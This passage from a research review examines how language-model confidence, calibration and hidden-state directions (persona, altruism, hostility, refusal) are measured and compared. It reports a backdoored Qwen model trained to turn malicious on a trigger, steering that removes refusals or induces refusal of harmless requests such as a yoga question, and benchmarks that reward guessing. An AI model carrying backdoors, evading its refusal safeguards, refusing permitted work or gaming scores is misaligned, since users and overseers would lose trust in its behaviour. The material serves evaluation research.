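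Measuring agreement between samples works well for detecting errors that vary from one sample to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Any measure of agreement would flag that answer. But such measures can miss a false claim that the model picked up from its training data, because the model can repeat it every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

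Recalibration doesn't find these errors either, because it makes the same change to all answers with the same confidence, right or wrong. Separating right answers from wrong ones requires information from outside the model's distribution, such as search results or graded answers to very similar questions.

### Internal estimate or manner of speaking

When a model writes "95%", the number may reflect an estimate the network computed for that answer. It may also be a habit of style, learned from text in which people attach such numbers to similar claims. Meyer and colleagues raise the possibility that it is "learned rhetoric".

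The high AUCs in their test rule out a fixed habit, since a model that always wrote 95% would score 0.5. But a model could still rank its answers fairly well without using any information about its own state, by writing lower numbers for obscure topics because people do. Comparing models on the same questions can help distinguish this habit from an internal estimate, because confidence based only on how a question looks should predict another model's errors as well as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison for P(IK), using two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which favours an internal estimate. However, the effect was small, and P(IK) is a trained output, not a number the model writes in its text.

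Results from the small models in Yax and colleagues' study suggest the opposite. Before training, the confidence values these models wrote were unrelated to their accuracy. Training quickly found a usable signal in their hidden states, so the information was probably already there but not reflected in their stated confidence. Ferdous's small vision model showed a similar gap between its stated confidence and its token probabilities.

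Stated confidence depends on the wording of the request in newer models too. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning or asked for the probability of being wrong. The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. Shifts of this size could come from noise in reporting a real estimate, and would probably be larger if the number were purely rhetorical. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

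Both readings can be partly true, and the balance seems to differ between models. In the best current models, stated confidence clearly helps predict which answers are right. It remains unclear whether that confidence reflects the network's internal state or how the question looks. The distinction matters most on unfamiliar questions, where a learned style of expressing confidence has the least basis.

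### Rewarding calibrated statements

Right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to state an honest number, because the number doesn't affect the reward. A developer could subtract the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. With a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 at c = 0.7 and 0.40 at c = 1. The first term is necessary. Without it, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0, whereas the honest answer would lose 0.21 on average.

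Several groups have trained models in similar ways. Meyer and colleagues describe LoVeC, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model attach a confidence to each statement in a long text. According to Hu and colleagues, rewarding explicit expressions of uncertainty reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Yax and colleagues' results suggest one reason, which is that a model can learn the task on familiar questions but still rely on concentration on unfamiliar ones.

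Kalai and colleagues argue that tests are a large part of the reason models are overconfident. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from such tests.

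They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Such a test measures confidence through behaviour, because it scores the decision to answer and needs no stated number. It would still not stop a model from giving a wrong answer that all its samples repeat, if its estimate of p is above the target.

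### Four kinds of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues propose extending the word "miscalibration" to many failures that researchers usually study separately. They distinguish four kinds by what the evaluator checks and what it should match:

| Kind | What the evaluator checks | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outputs | A distribution given in the prompt | Answering 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
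| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is right | Confidently miscounting the letters in a word |
| Distributional | The range of outputs | The range of valid answers | Writing every character from one group in the same clichéd speech |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability, or of an action's value | Actual success or usefulness | Using a thousand tokens to add 2 and 3 |

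Evaluators normally use ECE to measure the semantic kind. Here "semantic" refers to whether a claim is true, not to grouping replies by meaning. The formula can also score part of the metacognitive kind when the estimate is an explicit probability of success, as P(IK) is. It does not apply to the other two kinds, because no single output in them is right or wrong.

When a model is asked for random samples, measuring its calibration requires a distance between distributions. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for random numbers from named distributions and measured how far the samples would have to move to match the target. Training on such requests typically cut this distance by a factor of two to four, even for types of distribution not in the training set, though it sometimes made the models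 worse at arithmetic.

Hu and colleagues use medical diagnosis to show how the semantic and metacognitive kinds can diverge. A model may give a suitably low confidence in its diagnosis but still commit to it when it should ask for more information, because it was trained to favour giving an answer. The patient would then get a premature diagnosis even if the model's ECE were excellent.

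## Projections onto directions inside the model

Calibration can only be scored on answers that are right or wrong, so it can't measure traits such as altruism, hostility or a readiness to refuse. Researchers often look for these traits in a model's hidden states instead. They choose a direction to represent each trait and measure how far a hidden state extends along it. A logit margin is also a measurement along a direction, but that direction comes from the model's output matrix. Researchers have to construct the direction for a trait themselves and then show that it represents that trait.

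### Projection and cosine similarity

A hidden state h and a direction v are lists of numbers of the same length. The dot product h · v multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the length |h| is the square root of h · h. Two scores use these quantities:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

cosine similarity = (h · v) / (|h| · |v|)

A projection can be any number, but cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the state and the direction.

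Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the direction is (1, 0). State P is (2, 0) and state Q is (3, 4), so their projections are 2 and 3. P has a length of 2 and Q has a length of 5, so their cosines with the direction are 1 and 0.6. Q has the larger projection but the smaller cosine because it extends 3 units along the direction and 4 units perpendicular to it, while P lies entirely along the direction.

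Cosine similarity also depends on the zero point. Subtracting (0, 4) from both states gives (2, −4) and (3, 0). The projections are still 2 and 3, but the cosines are now 0.45 and 1, which reverses their order. Anyone reporting cosines therefore has to say whether they first subtracted an average state.

The sign of a projection can also be misleading. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface that predicts a chatbot's character from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It treats positive projections as expressing a trait and negative ones as expressing its opposite. This is correct only if zero lies between the projections for the trait and those for its opposite. A constant added to every hidden state could make all the projections positive, as with the logit margins of the model that always answered YES. The scale of the scores also varied widely between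 traits, so a higher score for one trait than for another did not mean that the chatbot had more of it.

### Building a direction

The most common method subtracts one average from another:

v = average h over examples with the trait − average h over examples without it

Suppose the examples with the trait have an average state of (6, 4) and the others an average of (2, 2). The direction is the difference, (4, 2). If the first number tracks the trait and the second tracks how much the text is about money, the direction reflects both, because the examples with the trait mentioned money more often. A new text at (6, 0), with a lot of the trait and no mention of money, therefore has the same projection, 5.4, as a text at (2, 8), with little of the trait and a lot about money.

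Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the examples. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used short scenes of similar length, structure and grammar in which another group either did or did not pose a threat. The researchers built each direction from 120 scenes of each kind and tested it on 300 others. Scenes on the same topic but without a threat had projections near zero or below, which suggests that the directions did not simply track the topic.

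Without such matching, the direction depends heavily on the method used to construct it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Kazei studied questions on which small models either made up an answer or said they didn't know. For Qwen3-1.7B, the direction from subtracting averages lay 63 degrees from the direction that a trained probe used. That angle corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, far above the value of about 0.02 expected between random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so the two directions are related, but they are not interchangeable. Kazei found that the subtraction had also picked up the questions' topics and how recent the events were.

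The token position determines what a projection can describe. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extract directions at three places: the last token of the prompt, the first token of the reply, and the average over the whole reply. A projection at the end of the prompt is taken before the model writes anything, so it can serve as a forecast of behaviour. An average over the reply also reflects the words the model has already written, so if a reply is openly hostile, a high projection on a hostility direction may add nothing to what a reader can see.

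How well a direction works also depends on the layer. In Abdurahman and colleagues' tests, the directions separated the scenes only modestly in early layers and much better in later ones. In Kazei's tests, the probe for refusals worked best at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B but at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. Trying every layer and reporting the best result also inflates the score slightly by chance, and Kazei warns that this could account for a lead of one or two percentage points over a simpler method.

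### Association tests on word embeddings

This way of measuring is older than today's language models. Earlier systems often used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to look for human biases in these lists. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment, Attenuated Bias* (2020) gives the association of a word w with two sets of words, A and B, as

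s(w) = average cosine(w, a) − average cosine(w, b)

where a runs over the words in A and b over those in B. The test then subtracts the average association of one group of words from that of another. If male names have an average association of 0.10 with career words over family words, and female names have −0.05, the difference is 0.15. Once every word's list has been scaled to length 1, s(w) is exactly the dot product of w with the average of A minus the average of B. The test is therefore a close relative of the projections that researchers now compute from hidden states.

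Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases known from psychological tests on people, and other researchers then began to use the score to predict how biased an application would be. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the score could predict this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They took two kinds of embedding, made them more or less biased, and trained applications on each version. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and might wrongly link "she" to a nurse when it referred to a farmer. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The researchers measured the applications' bias as the gap in precision or recall between groups.

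No relation held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task, where both tests rely on words for careers, but it appeared with only one of the two kinds of embedding. For recall on English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers changed the finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise measuring bias in the application itself. Their experiments covered only classifiers built on fixed embeddings, so they do not establish whether hidden states in current models predict behaviour. They do show that a plausible measure of this kind can fail.

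### What a disposition would require

Researchers who find a high projection on, say, an altruism direction may conclude that the model is disposed to act altruistically. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The direction encodes the trait, and not a topic or style that accompanied it in the examples.
2. The projection still separates the two kinds of case on new prompts.
3. Stronger projections go with stronger behaviour.
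4. The model uses the direction when it produces that behaviour.

Most studies test the direction on new prompts because this is easy to do. To check whether projections track behaviour, researchers have to measure both on the same prompts and rule out other differences between the prompts. To test whether the model uses the direction, they usually steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the hidden states while it generates text, and see whether its behaviour changes.

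### A direction that predicts the prompt but not the choice

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested most of these premises on one model, Gemma 3 4B. They started from the realization effect, a finding in economics that people who have lost money tend to take more risks while the loss exists only on paper, and fewer once they have settled it. They wrote pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either still open or closed, in settings such as casinos, budgets and academic projects. They ran the model on 756 pairs and, at layer 18, subtracted the average hidden state for open outcomes from the average for closed ones.

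The direction also worked on prompts that were not used to build it. In the table, a pair is in the right order if the closed version has the higher projection.

| Prompts | Pairs | Average difference in projection | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the direction | 756 | 417 | 89.2% |
| New, of the same kind | 756 | 413 | 91.1% |
| Asking for a wager or an investment | 324 | 137 | 80.6% |
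| New, written by DeepSeek | 28 | 444 | 92.9% |
| New, written by DeepSeek, on wagers or investments | 12 | 123 | 75.0% |

The separation was weakest on the prompts about wagers and investments, which matter most for predicting risky behaviour. Nine correct pairs out of 12 is also weak evidence, since guessing would get at least nine right about 7% of the time. The direction's meaning is less certain than it appears from the table. It may track a broad contrast between open and closed situations rather than whatever affects human risk-taking, and Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that their design can't distinguish the two.

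They then compared projections with the model's choices, a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. Across all the prompts, each standard deviation increase in projection was associated with a wager 84 francs larger. But the prompts differed in subject, amount, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, and which model had written them. If casino prompts had both high projections and large wagers, projections would correlate with wagers even if the direction had no influence on them. After the researchers controlled for these differences and for which version of the pair each prompt was, the difference fell from 84 francs to 5, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The much weaker link with the risk level hardly changed (from 0.136 to 0.134 points) and was borderline statistically significant.

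Comparing within pairs controls for wording more tightly. For each pair, Walsh and Barkett subtracted the open version's projection from the closed version's, and did the same for the choices. If strength mattered, pairs with a larger gap in projection would also have a larger gap in behaviour. The correlation was 0.072 for wagers, which means differences in projection explained about half a percent of the variation, and 0.001 for risk levels, where they explained essentially none.

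These two analyses set aside any average difference between open and closed prompts, so the direction could still influence wagers by the same amount in every pair. To test this, the researchers steered the model by adding the direction to the hidden state at the last token, at six strengths including zero, on 648 prompts. Pushing towards "closed" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength for both wagers and risk levels.

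Walsh and Barkett argue that the push was not simply too weak, because reversing it should then have moved the wagers the opposite way. This is unconvincing, since a push that is too weak would have no effect in either direction. They also steered at only one layer and one position, and more than a quarter of the prompts yielded no usable comparison. This intervention did not control the model's wagers, but a different one might.

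They also asked the model to label each situation as "paper" or "realised". It chose "realised" for about 17% of the closed situations and 14% of the open ones, so its answers barely differed between the two, although its hidden states did. This result is only suggestive because some of the prompts contained the instructions twice. Laubrock's experiments on German texts showed a similar gap between probes and answers.

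*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found a milder version of the same split for the Big Five personality traits. Linear directions for the traits were effective as probes but weaker for steering.

### Persona vectors

Other studies report that projections rise and fall with behaviour. Many build on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced these vectors in work with Anthropic and used them both to detect the traits and to change them by steering.

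*Neural Transparency* fits persona scores to traits by regression. For each system prompt, it projects the hidden state at the prompt's last token and compares the result with the trait level the prompt specified. A good fit shows that the model's hidden states reflect its instructions, but not how far the chatbot will follow them, because the paper compares the projections with the requested trait rather than with the chatbot's replies.

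Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compare projections with ratings of the model's replies. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B to respond maliciously when a short trigger came before the user's question and normally otherwise. They then projected the average hidden state over each reply onto a persona vector for evil. To measure behaviour, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate how evil each reply was from 0 to 100. They scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4.1-mini gave to each.

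Su and colleagues describe a "clear monotonic relationship" between projection and rating, which they show in a chart rather than as a correlation coefficient. Most of this relationship comes from the difference between replies with and without the trigger. Suppose replies without the trigger have projections around 0 and ratings around 5, and replies with it have projections around 10 and ratings around 80. The overall correlation would be close to 1 even if projection and rating were unrelated within each group. The projection would then show whether the trigger had worked, but not which of two malicious replies was worse.

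The design partly controls for wording, because the training examples paired the same questions with and without the trigger. But the hidden states come from the replies, so they include any effect of the malicious text itself. In a related analysis, the researchers measured how far training examples had moved the model along the evil direction, and found that larger shifts were associated with stronger evil behaviour after training. They describe all this evidence as correlational.

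### Altruism in strategic games

Games with money give a clearer measure of behaviour than a judge's rating. Sun and Zhang's *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Sun and Zhang kept the replies that a judge model classified as clear examples, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 20. They projected activations onto this direction using the dot product without dividing by the length of v, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

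The model then played six games with altruistic instructions, selfish instructions or none. In the dictator game, for example, it received $100 and decided how much to give to another player. Altruistic instructions produced higher projections, higher ratings for altruism and more generous choices. Games in which these instructions raised the ratings more also had larger projections. Sun and Zhang give no correlation coefficient, and they did not control for wording, because they varied the instructions themselves. A model told to be generous will probably both write about generosity and give more, so projections and giving could rise together whether or not the direction influenced the giving.

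Instructions to be selfish gave much the same projections and ratings as no instructions. The model may have been self-interested to begin with, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. In the second case, a low projection would indicate only the absence of whatever the altruistic examples had in common, not that the model is selfish.

Unlike comparing prompts, steering keeps the prompt the same, so wording can't explain a change in the model's behaviour. Adding the altruism direction at a strength of 3 raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Steering the other way worked less well. Gifts fell slightly as the strength was lowered to −2, but stronger negative steering increased the amounts offered in two of the games.

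When Sun and Zhang steered a model more strongly along a direction for forgiveness, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in several games. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously kept all the money, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent small amounts, around $30, to avoid unnecessary risk. A projection onto this direction could therefore indicate fairly well how forgiving the model sounds but predict its choices poorly. Researchers who report that a projection tracks behaviour need to say whether they measured the model's words or its choices.

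Successful steering also does not guarantee that projections rank situations correctly. Abdurahman and colleagues built a hostility direction and found that steering along it raised the average hostility of replies from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. They also simulated a town of 25 characters, split into two groups and all run by a language model. They told some characters that the other group threatened their safety and resources, and told others that it threatened their values and traditions.

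On the hostility direction, the statements about values projected 6.4 standard deviations above statements that denied any threat, and the statements about safety projected 3.9 above them. In the simulation, however, the threat to safety raised the rate of hostile acts more, with a coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.16 for the threat to values. Anyone who had used the projections to predict which threat would cause more conflict would have been wrong. One possible reason is that the researchers projected the statements on their own, while the characters acted in situations that also included their plans, memories and conversations.

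### Word associations and altruistic choices

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared the "implicit associations" of 24 models with their own descriptions of themselves and with their choices. The name suggests a measurement inside the model, like the test on word embeddings, but Andric used no embeddings or hidden states. The models sorted 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest" by writing their answers, and the score was

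score = P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

The positive words included "selfless" and "charitable", and the negative ones "selfish" and "greedy". Sorting these correctly requires little more than knowing what they mean. Andric acknowledges that the test measures explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

In the behavioural test, the models chose between two options in 17 situations, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it or donate it. They picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The correlation between a model's association score and its choices was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.57. The correlation between self-description and choices was 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With only 24 models, these intervals include both no relation and a fairly strong one. The association scores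 also had little room to vary, since 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. A pilot study with eight models had found a correlation of −0.63, which shows how unstable estimates from such small samples can be.

Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, because their self-descriptions averaged 77.5% and their altruistic choices 65.6%. But the two percentages are on different scales. The first is an average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%, and is not a prediction of how often a model will choose the altruistic option. The choices also depended on the format, since every model always chose the balanced option when an earlier version included one.

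The study compares three kinds of written answer, so it gives no evidence about whether projections predict altruism. Its weak correlations are a reason to test models' choices directly instead of relying on their statements about generosity.

### Refusal directions

The best-known use of directions in AI safety is to study refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. They took the difference between the average activations on the two sets at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that separate the user's instruction from the reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens therefore has 160 candidate directions. They chose the candidate that most changed whether the model refused while having little effect on its other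 behaviour.

Choosing a direction by its effect on behaviour tests the fourth premise as part of the method. Adding the chosen direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, treats choosing a direction by its effect as the standard for such work. Its own probe was chosen only for how well it fitted the data, which is the main reason the paper reports the models' behaviour but makes no claim about the mechanism.

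The direction strongly affects refusals, but what it represents is still unclear. The harmful and harmless prompts differed both in content and in how the model was about to respond, so a high projection could mean that the model has detected a harmful request, that it is about to refuse, or both. Arditi and colleagues note that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

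Later research suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside the model. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later position. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this finding to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless prompts by five standard deviations but was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.16.

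A model may stop refusing requests that it should refuse because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but fails to act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that the first case calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to how the model uses its knowledge. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but well-tested projections onto the harm and refusal directions could. Projections are more useful for this than as a replacement for counting refusals.

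Zhong and Li give a reason why a projection onto the refusal direction can fail to predict whether a model will refuse. In two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found that a direction for a compliant persona could prevent refusals, and that it acted in later layers than those that compute the refusal signal. The two directions were far from opposite, with cosines of −0.18 and −0.28, so the persona did not simply cancel the signal. A projection measured before the persona acts could therefore correctly show a strong refusal signal in a model that goes on to comply.

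Kazei's experiments show that a reply can open like a refusal and still give an answer. They used questions the model can't answer, and Kazei did not test whether the same direction handles harmful requests. On 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed the hidden state along the refusal direction by slightly less than the state's own length. After this push, 97% of replies opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden states, led to refusals about as often. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, much as first-token probabilities mostly describe how a reply starts.

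Kazei also found that three directions each changed the openings of most replies: one from the probe, one from a tool that splits hidden states into many small features, and one optimised to make the opening words likely. These directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. The direction with the strongest effect was not the one that best separated refusals from wrong answers, so a projection onto "the" refusal direction depends on which one the researcher picks.

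Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the question helps show whether the probe's result reflects the model's internal state. Kazei's probe distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers better than the best text-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the lead was only 2.2 points, within the normal variation of the test, so the hidden states may have added no information beyond the wording of those questions.

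The other control repeats the steering with a random direction of the same size, since any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model's behaviour. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steering Llama-3.1-8B along the harmfulness direction at first appeared to reverse 23% of its judgements. When the researchers repeated the test at a matched size and added a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none. They now base their claim that a model uses this direction on Qwen2.5-14B, where steering reversed 33% of judgements.

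## Comparing models with these measures

A logit margin of 3 or a projection of 40 can mean different things in two models, because each model has its own logit scale, list of tokens and arrangement of hidden states. Calibration scores have fixed units, but they depend on how hard each model finds the questions. Evaluators therefore have to convert some of these numbers and hold other conditions constant before comparing models.

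### Logit margins

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studies how three families of open models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. It reports probabilities alongside logits, partly because the absolute scale of logits often differs between models.

Suppose two models have these margins on four yes-or-no questions:

| | YES is right | YES is right | NO is right | NO is right |
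|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

In Model 1, the average margin is 3 higher when YES is right than when NO is right. In Model 2, it is only 0.6 higher. But both models rank the questions perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of that model's margins (1.58 and 0.32) gives 1.9 for both. We can compare AUC and the threshold offset directly between models because the scale cancels out.

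Standardising also removes a difference that can affect behaviour. If a program samples between YES and NO at a temperature of 1, Model 1 answers NO to the first question about 2% of the time and Model 2 about 31% of the time. Standardised margins and AUC can compare how much information the logits contain, but predicting sampled answers requires the probabilities at the temperature the product uses. Both models also need the same questions, wording and answer labels, since changing the labels alone reversed the ranking in one of the Qwen3 models.

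### Log-likelihoods and bits per byte

Log-likelihood per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. The sentence "The Colosseum is in Rome." has 25 characters, each of which takes one byte. Suppose Model 1 splits it into 6 tokens and Model 2 into 10:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Log-likelihood of the sentence | −12 | −13 |
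| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Model 2 looks better per token because it predicts smaller pieces, which are individually easier. But Model 1 gives the whole sentence a probability 2.7 times as high. Bits per byte puts the models in the right order:

bits per byte = −log-likelihood / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

For Model 1 this is 12 / (0.693 × 25), or 0.69. The conversion makes models comparable only on the same text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Russian letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so a lower figure for Russian would not show that a model predicts Russian better than English.

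Tokenizers can also change which answer a model appears to choose. Suppose two models both give option A a log-likelihood of −6 and option B −5, and both split B into three tokens. The first model splits A into three tokens and the second splits it into five. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives B a score of −1.67 in both models, but gives A −2.0 in the first and −1.2 in the second. The evaluator therefore records B for the first model and A for the second, although both models assign the same probabilities to the two options. Dividing by the number of bytes instead would give the same choice for both models.

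### Projections

A direction from one model can't be used in another. The hidden states may have different lengths, and even if they have the same length, the first number in one model has no particular relation to the first number in the other. An evaluator can instead build a direction in each model from the same examples, run both models on the same neutral texts, and use these as a shared baseline:

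standardised projection = (projection − average on neutral texts) / standard deviation on neutral texts

For example, if a model's neutral texts average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, a projection of 40 is 2 standard deviations above that baseline. If another model's neutral texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a projection of 6 is 3 standard deviations above its baseline, so the smaller projection is further from its baseline in standard deviations.

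This difference doesn't show that the second model is more hostile, or has more of whatever trait the direction represents. The standard deviation also depends on how much unrelated variation the direction picks up, and the direction may represent the trait better in one model than in the other. To interpret the difference, an evaluator would have to measure behaviour in both models and check whether the same standardised projection corresponds to the same amount of the behaviour.

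Some measures of hidden states need no direction. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three such measures. The first is the lowest average entropy of the model's next-token predictions as the text gets longer. The other two measure how many dimensions the hidden states spread over. The researchers divided each by its largest possible value, so all three lie between 0 and 1.

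Scores that share a range can still mean different things for different models. If two networks both spread their hidden states over about 100 dimensions, but one has 1,000 dimensions available and the other 4,000, their scores are 0.10 and 0.025. It is also uncertain how the three measures relate to performance. All nine correlations with three benchmarks were negative, from about −0.32 to −0.75, but only one was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and that was before any correction for running nine tests. Entropy also fell as model size increased (correlation −0.85), so size may explain much of its link with benchmark scores. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using these measures to complement benchmarks rather than replace them.

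### Open and closed models in one table

Evaluators can't compute projections for a closed model because its developer doesn't release the network. Log-probabilities are available for only some closed models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes the planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence for only three of its 11 models: GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

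One way around this is to score open models by log-likelihood and closed models by what they write. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, did this with 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions, each with three options. For open models, they picked the option with the highest log-likelihood per token. Closed models had to write the number of an option inside a tag, and any reply in another format counted as wrong. The results appear in a single table, which includes these models:

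| Model | Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written answer | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | Written answer | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Log-likelihood | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Log-likelihood | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written answer | 86.5% |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that closed models are still ahead but that specialised open models are catching up. The best closed model leads the best open one by only 1.5 points, and chance could produce a difference of about that size with 1,500 questions. The two scoring methods may also give results that differ by more than 1.5 points. On MMLU, the first-token and written accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by more than seven points.

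It is hard to predict whether any bias would favour the open or the closed models. The closed models saw all three options together and could compare them, whereas the description of the log-likelihood method mentions only the question in the prompt. But only the closed models could lose points for formatting. The researchers could have measured the difference by also having the open models write their answers, but they don't report doing so.

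*MORABLES* avoids the mixture by using one rule for every model. It asks models to choose the moral of a fable from five options and takes the first token they generate as the answer. The researchers compared this rule with log-probabilities on 100 fables. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by generated token and 71.0% by log-probability, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

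That is reassuring for the two models tested, but both almost always reply with a valid letter. In the main experiment, 9.8% of Mistral 7B's replies and 8.0% of Mixtral 8x22B's were invalid. Scoring by log-probabilities would have assigned a letter to each of those replies, and some of the letters would have been right. Removing the worked example from the prompt lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 70.6% to 50.4%, mostly because of invalid formats. Using the same rule for every model makes the procedure fair, but the result can still reflect how well each model follows the format.

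### The Brier score and accuracy

Calibration scores can be compared across models without converting units, but accuracy strongly affects some of them. In 2024, *Safetywashing* measured how closely two of these scores followed MMLU accuracy across 26 chat models. With lower scores counted as better, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The figures were 98.6% and 2.5% for base models, and 98.5% and 15.2% for image classifiers tested on a standard set of photographs. The capability benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which is lower than the Brier score's correlation with accuracy.

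The reason is the refinement part of the Brier score, which shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.60. Another is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model Y | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

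Model Y has the better Brier score, even though Model X is perfectly calibrated and Model Y is not. *Safetywashing* accepts the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy usually stays about the same, but calls it "highly misleading" for comparing models. A lower Brier score in a larger model is therefore not evidence of progress in safety. The paper recommends RMS calibration error instead, but cautions that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

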